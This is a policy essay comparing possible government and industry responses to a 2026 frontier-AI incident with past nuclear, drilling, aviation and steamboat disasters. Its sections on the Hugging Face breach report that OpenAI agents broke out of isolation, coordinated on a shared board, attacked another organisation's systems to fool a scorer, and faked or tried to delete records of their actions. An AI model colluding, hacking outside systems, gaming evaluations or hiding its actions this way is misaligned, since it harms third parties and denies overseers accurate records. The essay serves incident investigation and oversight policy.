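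Some signs should appear before a takeover. The government might require security clearances for laboratory staff, make research secret by default, or keep a veto over releases after the emergency that justified it had passed. An 18-day shutdown that ended in a promise to cooperate is a weak sign. The SAFE AI Act would be a stronger one, but its sponsors would still leave the companies in private hands.

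## Does it matter that AI has no regulator of its own?

If AI firms stay in private hands, somebody has to write rules for them and check that they comply. Nobody in the federal government has that job. Reactors and oil rigs each had a regulator of their own before the disasters, which is an obvious objection to using them as precedents.

The claim is that the government tightened control within months of Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon because an agency with legal power over the industry already existed. Frontier AI has no such agency in the United States, so by this reasoning the response to an AI incident would be slower and weaker. That forecast covers the speed and strictness of the response, but not whether Congress would create a new agency. The lack of a regulator could even make that more likely, because officials could not calm the public by renaming an old one.

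### What the existing regulators could do

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could act without waiting for Congress. Its first inspectors reached the plant at about 10 a.m., six hours after the accident began. In May 1979 it ordered other reactors from the same supplier to stay shut until their owners made changes. It paused new licences and kept the plant's undamaged reactor closed for six years. It already employed inspectors, so it could station them at every plant.

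Interior Secretary Salazar had similar advantages in 2010. He halted deepwater drilling less than six weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. A federal judge blocked the order in June as too broad, but the law plainly gave Salazar power to suspend drilling, so he was able to issue a redrafted order in July. By contrast, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, it was stretching a power not designed for AI models.

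An existing agency also gives investigators something to examine. The Kemeny Commission could read the NRC's files, question its staff and say which habits had to change. A commission on an AI incident could examine the firm in the same way, but without a dedicated AI regulator it would find little to examine in government.

### Promotion and policing in one agency

The existing regulators also contributed to what went wrong. The Minerals Management Service both leased the seabed and inspected the rigs, and it tended to put revenue ahead of safety. It had approved a BP spill-response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, though walruses don't live there. No federal rule required the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew misread, or specified how to carry it out.

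Congress has repeatedly created this conflict by making one agency both promote and regulate an industry. It did so with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954 and with the FAA, which had a legal duty to promote air travel until Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. Separating the two jobs doesn't fix the problem quickly, since the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC still leaned towards promotion in its early years.

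So AI's lack of a regulator has one advantage, that nobody has yet built in the conflict, but it may not last. All three of the main bills before Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose central purpose is to help American business. The federal office that tests AI models is already there. The department is a reasonable place to find technical staff, but an agency that answers to a commerce secretary would start out in a position similar to the old drilling bureau's.

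### Airport security before 9/11

Aviation security before the 9/11 attacks was more like AI is now. The FAA and the airlines split responsibility for it, and nobody was in charge of the whole system. The FAA's rules even let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches. Congress still created the TSA within 69 days of the attacks.

The creation of the TSA in 2001 is the best evidence against the claim that a missing regulator slows the response. But Congress was responding to nearly 3,000 deaths, and the new agency had an obvious job. An AI incident might lack both advantages. The airport checkpoints already existed, so the government only had to replace the people who worked at them, and the law gave it a year to do so. An AI inspectorate would have to work out what to inspect and then hire people the AI firms also want.

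### Steamboats, 1838 to 1871

The United States has built a regulator for a dangerous new machine almost from nothing before. It took 33 years.

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded moments after it left a landing in Cincinnati. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. That July Congress passed a safety law that required owners to have their boats inspected. The law never defined a safe boiler, so one inspector could pass a boat that another would have refused. It left the choice of inspectors to federal judges in each district, who knew little about boilers. Most people who did know about boilers were disqualified because they made money from building them.

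The next big change took 14 years. On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River after racing a rival boat. It had about 500 people and two lifeboats aboard, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a second Act 33 days later, which listed the materials allowed in boilers, required a test under water pressure, and made pilots and engineers get licences. But it still relied heavily on local officials for enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it was built to carry. More than 1,700 of them died, by one common estimate. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a national Steamboat Inspection Service, which could set rules, license crews and investigate accidents.

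Congress passed steamboat safety laws quickly in both 1838 and 1852, but it took a generation to create an agency with enough knowledge and authority to make them work. The comparison with AI is loose, because Congress in 1838 had almost no experience of regulating private industry, whereas a modern Congress could copy the NRC or the FAA. But the shortage of inspectors who understand the technology and have no stake in it seems likely to recur.

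These cases suggest that the lack of an AI regulator would do little to stop Congress from passing a law after a bad enough incident. But it weakens the case for expecting officials to impose and enforce strict rules within months, as they did on reactors and rigs, unless something else could do a regulator's work in the meantime.

### The federal testing office

The closest thing to a federal AI regulator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Firms let it test their models by agreement, but it cannot make a firm hand over a model, fix it or hold it back.

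The center also has a small budget and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its findings on models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

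Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention, which it needs. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, and that secrecy isn't encouraging.

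The outside auditors that the White House wants in place by 31 December are a poor substitute for a public inspector, because the AI firms would choose and pay them.

### What the state laws require

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that make frontier developers report some incidents, and all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in July that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not meet that definition. Three of the definition's four categories apply only after somebody has been harmed.

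| Reportable event | Harm required | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No such theft, and nobody hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nowhere near |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but nobody hurt |
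| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and must not come from a test designed to elicit the deception | Disputed |

Only the fourth category could cover a near miss, and a developer has to report under it only if every part applies. The test probably didn't rule the incident out, since OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, not whether its models would deceive it. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest part to meet was the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, because the breach hurt nobody and cost fairly little.

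One of those doubts has since shrunk. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study whether AI systems behave safely, reported in August that agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer. But it took an outside review to establish this, so a law should not wait until such facts are known to require a report. Arnold and Llerena make this point themselves, and would have firms report anything unexpected that changes their understanding of the risk, including from unreleased models.

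Even a mandatory report wouldn't have revealed much. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more than that. Some of these laws also limit what a state can share from its assessments of models that firms use internally, so a warning could reach a state office and go no further. A reporting law needs competent people to review the reports. Reactor operators had to report to the NRC before 1979, but the Kemeny Commission found that the agency had no systematic way of searching those reports for danger signals.

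### The European Commission

The European Union does have a regulator for frontier models. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand information, investigate, and fine a firm up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The July breach was an early test of those powers. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' break-ins, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The office had judged that the documents the firms volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the firms monitor the use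 of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the firms' replies.

The Commission may have no authority over these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both firms' agents broke out during testing. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, Europe's regulator will have the same gap as the American state laws, which are also a poor fit for an accident that happens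 inside a laboratory and injures no one. The most alarming incidents of 2026 were of that type. The old drilling bureau had a similar gap because it had no rule on the pressure test.

The Commission's requests still matter, because it can fine a firm that ignores them. European officials may well learn things about an American accident that American officials don't know. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so Washington could ask for it.

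### Who examined the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and then METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

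*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the researchers' access to OpenAI. The three first arrived on the evening of 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general account of the terms.

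Within those limits, the review found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the solutions to their test. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale.

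This was more than OpenAI had to allow, as the reviewers acknowledge. They also say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But consent is a weak basis for an investigation, as one of their footnotes shows. METR depends on good relations with AI firms, and the team knew that a harsh report might discourage firms from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. That concern affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their findings.

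A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of setting very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. That seems harsh given how much the company handed over, but the exclusions do matter. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff, search training data for the origin of the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. Since OpenAI's planned remedy was out of scope, the public has only the company's word that it would work. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the reviewers' 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the reviewers had not seen it beforehand.

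### An investigator with subpoena power

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI used a September article in The Guardian to propose a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can compel people to hand over evidence, operators must preserve wreckage and records, and outside experts can take part. An AI version could demand documents and testimony, and would have its own staff to examine the models, with help from groups such as METR.

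They suggest several limits to protect the firms. An investigation would open only when an incident met clear triggers, and it could cover only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that a firm did not face several inquiries at once.

The NTSB works partly because it cannot punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power and aviation. It finds that reporting systems are rarely good at both learning from accidents and holding companies accountable, because people report less to an agency that might fine them. Aviation separates the two jobs. Pilots report their own mistakes to a program that NASA runs for the FAA, and they trust it more because NASA does not regulate airlines.

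A firm might therefore object that subpoenas would destroy the openness OpenAI showed in July. The objection is fair, but METR's footnote suggests otherwise. With subpoena power, an investigator would not have to worry about being invited back. Plane makers and airlines also cooperate with the NTSB even though they know it can compel them.

The triggers for an investigation look harder to get right. Arnold and Llerena criticised the state laws for making a report depend on facts that only an investigation would uncover, and badly chosen triggers would have the same defect. The trigger would have to be something visible from outside, such as an AI agent entering another organisation's systems without permission. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified on the day OpenAI admitted it.

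In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to make a written case, before releasing a model, that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. For example, if a firm had claimed that its models could not break out of a sealed network, a single escape would be an incident. The firm would have 24 hours to tell the government, which could investigate and require changes across the industry. Ortega applies the scheme only to publicly released models, so a breakout in an internal test would fall outside it, though he notes that the government could extend it.

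Cost is a more practical difficulty. The METR and Redwood team used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to review the Hugging Face incident. That equals 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget, before salaries. Even then, the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. By May 2026, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. Few of these would need a review on this scale, but an investigator with CAISSI's budget could not afford many such reviews.

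The strongest objection is that an investigator without a regulator can do little with what it learns. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and it relies on the FAA to turn them into rules. An AI board could send its recommendations only to the firms and Congress. That still seems better than the present arrangement, because a public finding would help courts, customers and legislators even if no agency acted on it. The board would also save time after a disaster. The Kemeny Commission had to wait for Congress to grant it subpoena power, and the Deepwater Horizon commission never got it because the Senate did not approve it.

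If Congress does create a regulator in the Commerce Department, it will probably be tempted to put the investigator there too. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1974 Congress moved it out, because the board could hardly judge the FAA's part in a crash while both belonged to the same department.

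## Does it matter that a few private firms build AI?

The utilities set up their own inspectorate before President Carter sent Congress his plan for the NRC. It is probably the most successful case of an American industry policing itself, and Bhardwaj wants AI firms to copy it. Whether they could depends more on what they compete over and how badly one firm's accident hurts the others than on how many firms there are. These factors also affect how easily a government could control the firms after an incident.

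### Four industries at the time of their shocks

| | Size | What the firms competed over | What they did together about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear utilities, 1979 | Several dozen utilities, about 70 working reactors | Very little, since most had a local monopoly | Set up an inspectorate within nine months |
| Airlines, 2001 | About a dozen large passenger airlines | Fares and routes | Nothing comparable on security; the state took over screening |
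| Offshore oil companies, 2010 | Between 40 and 50 companies lost control of a well in the Gulf from 1996 to 2009 | Leases and technology | Set up a shared company to contain spills and a safety centre inside their lobby group |
| Frontier AI developers, 2026 | Four leading American firms: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | Customers, staff, computing power and the technical lead | Made voluntary pledges; only SpaceXAI joined an alliance to share security tools |

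The oil figure also covers shallow water and depends on whether a company's affiliates count separately. Deepwater drilling was a smaller business, and Salazar's 2010 halt stopped work on 33 exploration wells. The AI figure leaves out Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developers, some of which are only months behind the leaders.

Having few firms was not enough to make an industry cooperate. After Three Mile Island, the many US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still operates. There were fewer airlines, but they left security to the state after 9/11.

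### How the utilities policed themselves

The Kemeny Commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They wanted to learn from the nuclear navy, which had an exceptional safety record. INPO's first chief was a retired admiral, Eugene Wilkinson, according to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

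The fullest description of INPO's methods is in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon commission's 2011 report. By then mergers had left 26 utilities running 104 reactors at 66 sites. The system worked like this:

1. **Inspection.** Every two years a team of about 20 people inspected each site. A third of them were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator.
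2. **Grading.** INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.
3. **Peer pressure.** Each year INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1.
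4. **Insurance.** The utilities' mutual insurer saw the grades and charged the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to arrange equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover, and none ever left.
5. **The regulator.** INPO kept its reports confidential, but it met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

This took several years to develop. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began showing chief executives an assessment of their plants in 1983 and later turned it into a numerical grade, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

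The industry began to take INPO seriously after the Peach Bottom case. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems at the Pennsylvania plant, including workers asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded inadequately, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had the expertise and could embarrass the company, but the NRC had the power to close the plant.

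The industry's record improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant ran at 63 per cent of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns, according to figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years and operators were gaining experience. The system also missed corrosion that ate deep into the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years before anyone found it in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has also questioned whether an inspectorate can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

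INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times what the federal AI testing office gets now. INPO matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected.

### Why the utilities accepted it

The standard explanation for the nuclear industry's reform after Three Mile Island comes from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Bhardwaj's phrase about the AI firms echoes that title. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and an industry transformed afterward because the utilities had learned that the public would judge all of them by the worst one. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, points out that federal law also made the utilities each other's insurers.

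The utilities could also be frank with one another. A power company in Ohio sold electricity in Ohio, so it lost no customers by telling a company in Georgia how it had fixed a valve. Even so, *Changing Business as Usual* quotes industry officials who told Rees that each utility had been an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. Fear brought them together within months, which is the most encouraging part for anyone who hopes an AI incident would lead companies to cooperate.

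When some states later opened their electricity markets to competition, nuclear utilities continued to share safety information, though they kept some information private, including costs, marketing data and the details of each plant's inspection results. So a body like INPO can survive competition, at least if it has already had years to earn trust and its members depend on it for insurance.

The nuclear industry now offers a better test of whether competitive newcomers would join. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The NRC's chair calls INPO's inspections far more intrusive than his own agency's. One industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers question anything that doesn't directly add to profits, and Aalo Atomics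 said it was too early to commit. Most of the companies have never run a reactor, so insurers have had little chance to press them. Several may still join, and Oklo, which is backed by Sam Altman, says it hopes to. But Silicon Valley entrepreneurs started many of the new reactor companies, and in money and temperament these firms are much closer to the AI developers than the utilities of 1979 were.

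James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, gave five reasons for its success. One was that it dealt with nuclear safety "and nothing else". INPO does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power.

### The oil companies and the airlines

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to build its own version of INPO, and thought the industry had the money and the motive to do so. But it expected difficulties because oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities, their technology was more secret, and executives would want assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both wrote the industry's technical standards and lobbied for it. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had sunk to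 the "lowest common denominator". API had also spent years resisting a federal rule that would have made every offshore company run a full safety management system.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) replied that the Deepwater Horizon commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of one incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). Nuclear utilities had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from Three Mile Island. The oil industry did form a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside API (American Petroleum Institute, 2020). The centre accredits the firms that audit its members and pools their accident data. It has nothing like the closed meeting held by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, where chief executives hear one another's grades.

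The oil companies were quicker to share equipment, which rivals can do without looking inside each other's operations. By July 2010, before the leak had stopped for good, four of the largest had pledged $1 billion to a joint company that would keep gear ready to cap the next runaway well.

In offshore drilling, government regulation seems to matter more than the character of the companies. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies drilled in both. European regulators required safety management systems, while the American regulator did not.

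The airlines had long worked closely with the FAA on crashes, because a crash on one airline frightened everyone's passengers. But they competed on fares, so they treated security checkpoints as a cost and hired contractors to run them cheaply. Within weeks of the 9/11 attacks, airline executives were asking Washington to take over the checkpoints. Congress had already given the industry up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees, 11 days after the attacks, because the country couldn't do without air travel.

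The kind of incident may therefore matter as much as the kind of industry. The utilities and oil companies had caused their own disasters and had to win back trust. The airlines could say that an enemy had used their planes to attack the country. If terrorists used a frontier model to make a weapon, the AI firms could say much the same, and would probably be glad to hand the state some work, such as vetting users.

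### What the AI firms have tried

The AI developers believe they share a reputation. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and the same day Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft publicly agreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips across the industry, had opposed the idea two days earlier (Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) had found a similar split in July over openly published models, where companies' positions tended to follow how they earned their money.

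The most concrete result of the September agreement was a promise that each firm could keep without the others. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to it at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. This resembles the NRC's resident inspectors more than INPO, except that the firm grants the evaluators access and can presumably revoke it.

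A firm that makes a promise alone also judges for itself whether it has kept it. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have reached that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Under INPO's system, engineers from other companies would have helped judge whether it had.

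A collective slowdown is much harder. High-ranking employees of several laboratories acknowledged in a July statement that the firms were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and asked to represent all other paying subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), also for the Associated Press, reports their claim that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to improve products more slowly than they would under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a firm slowing down on its own, or to the firms asking for regulation.

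Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, and the suit may well fail. It also challenges a slowdown, not mutual inspection. Mutual inspection would be easier to defend in court because it need not limit what anyone sells. But company lawyers tend to be cautious, and a suit like this gives them a reason to advise against cooperating with rivals.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman said the firms need not wait for one. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. The suspicion is reasonable, since firms that agree on how fast to improve their products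 could also agree on prices. Most of the difficulty would disappear if a regulator set the limits itself, but the AI firms, unlike the nuclear utilities, are trying to cooperate without a regulator.

The industry's other response came after the Hugging Face breach, when Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July. Its members build and share open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not on the list, so the firms whose models broke into other people's systems are not members. The alliance announced no inspections or grades, and no penalties for members that behave badly. In its founding statement, the alliance also urges policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The Deepwater Horizon commission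 disliked the same combination of safety work and advocacy in API.

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the breach should end the "illusion" that voluntary initiatives can replace government oversight (*AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*). Branch wants mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reports and regulators who can remove dangerous systems. The criticism is a little unfair to the alliance, which set out to share tools and never offered itself as a regulator. The tools may also be useful, much as the oil companies' capping equipment was. But Branch is right about self-policing in general, and INPO's history supports the point, since Peach Bottom's managers gave way only after the NRC had shut the plant.

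Rivalry among the AI firms is an important difference if a forecaster is predicting that they will build an inspection body like INPO after an accident. They share a common fear, as the nuclear utilities did, but they compete directly, and no insurer or regulator makes membership necessary. Having only four leading firms may make such a body harder to build, because INPO could borrow an inspector from a distant utility with nothing to gain, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a direct competitor's secrets. Rivalry is not a reason to doubt a prediction of stricter public rules, because the oil companies were rivals too and still got stricter rules after Deepwater Horizon.

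### Easy to stop, hard to do without

Some people conclude from the small number of frontier firms that the state could easily supervise them, or seize them if it had to, while others conclude the opposite. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had to find two inspectors per site for dozens of sites. The same ratio would require eight inspectors for the four AI firms, though each firm would be a far bigger job than a reactor. In June 2026, one letter to one company was enough to take two leading models away from every customer (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

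The June episode also supports the opposite conclusion, that the state needs these firms too much to be strict with them. Officials learned of the alleged danger from Amazon, a competitor. Anthropic said the same flaw existed in rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Siddiqui 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*), which the government left on sale. Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was wrong or the government had singled it out. When the Commerce Department began to relent, federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back.

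The clearest sign of dependence on private AI firms comes from the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Around the same time, the Pentagon was declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also has little control over such uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed children at an Iranian school, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). One reported use doesn't prove that the armed forces could not have managed with another company's model, but it does suggest that replacing a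 model during a war is harder than declaring its supplier a risk.

During the Deepwater Horizon spill, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar could order other companies to stop drilling, but the government had neither the equipment nor the expertise to plug BP's well, so it had to rely on the company that had caused the leak. Officials would probably be in the same position if a frontier model escaped its developer's control. They could order a shutdown, but the developer's engineers would know best where the model had been running and what it could reach.

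If the firms are easy to stop and hard to do without, officials will probably stop them quickly and soon let them resume, as they did with commercial flights after the 9/11 attacks and with Anthropic's models in June. By contrast, the NRC could keep Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor shut for years, partly because it was one of about 70 reactors and the country could buy its electricity elsewhere.

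If the government closed one of the four firms for a year, its customers could move to the other three. A fault common to all four would be harder to handle, because the government would have to choose between living with the danger and doing without frontier AI. The break-ins of 2026 involved agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a shared fault is a realistic possibility.

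## Does it matter that AI is global and has many uses?

If a dangerous fault turned up in all four leading American firms' models, the US government could order them to stop. Americans might not be much safer, because developers in other countries would carry on. The order would also stop much harmless work. The drilling halt after Deepwater Horizon raised both problems in a milder form.

After each of the three disasters, the US government could carry out most of the response alone. A reactor sits on one site and needs an NRC licence to run. An oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico needs a federal lease and a permit for each well. Even after 9/11, when the attackers were foreign, the government controlled its own airspace, and the FAA could require foreign airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors on planes landing in the US. Forecasters who expect similar steps after an AI incident usually assume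 that a government can remove the danger by stopping the dangerous activity at home.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

Oil companies lease the Gulf seabed from the federal government under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act. The Act lets the Interior Department suspend any activity under a lease or permit that threatens "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage" to life, property or the environment. On 28 May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar used this power to stop new deepwater drilling, which the department defined as drilling in more than 500 feet of water, for six months. Crews on 33 wells had to make them safe and stop drilling, but the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil kept operating, as did more than 4,500 wells in shallow water.

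Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sued with other companies, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), he accepted that the department could suspend drilling, but found that it had not explained why one blowout made every rig a danger, or why it had not considered judging the rigs individually. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The department's safety report had also implied that seven outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, when five of them had never agreed to it.

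The ruling changed almost nothing in the Gulf. Salazar announced the same day that a new order was coming, so companies had little reason to pay for restarting. When the department asked an appeals court to suspend the ruling, the judges refused because they saw no sign that drilling was about to resume. Salazar issued the second order on 12 July. It defined the banned work by equipment type instead of depth and gave fuller reasons, but the appeals court's later opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (Southwick 2013), described it as the same "in scope and substance". Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. The appeals court reversed this because the injunction had barred enforcing the old order but had not barred issuing a new one.

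Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early and 137 days after the first order. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010), each company that wanted to resume drilling had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it was following all the rules. Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* by IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association.

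Forecasts of job losses from the moratorium ranged from 10,000 to 46,000. The federal agencies' own study, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (September 2010), put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000. The agencies estimated that companies would spend about $1.8 billion less on drilling over six months, which comes to about 19,500 jobs at roughly $92,000 of spending per job. They kept only 40 to 60 per cent of that figure, because the halt was temporary and BP was spending billions on the clean-up in the same region. They admitted that they did not know the right percentage, and a government estimating job losses from its own policy has an interest in a low estimate.

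The employment data available at the time support a fairly low figure. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on deepwater drilling, employment rose by 0.7 per cent between April and July, against 0.6 per cent nationally. Of the more than 300,000 people claiming unemployment benefit in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, 820 linked their claim to the moratorium. But self-employed people could not claim, and the agencies expected small businesses to suffer most. The agencies also expected the Gulf to produce about 82,000 fewer barrels of oil a day in 2011, or roughly 1.5 per cent of American output. The companies would pump that oil later.

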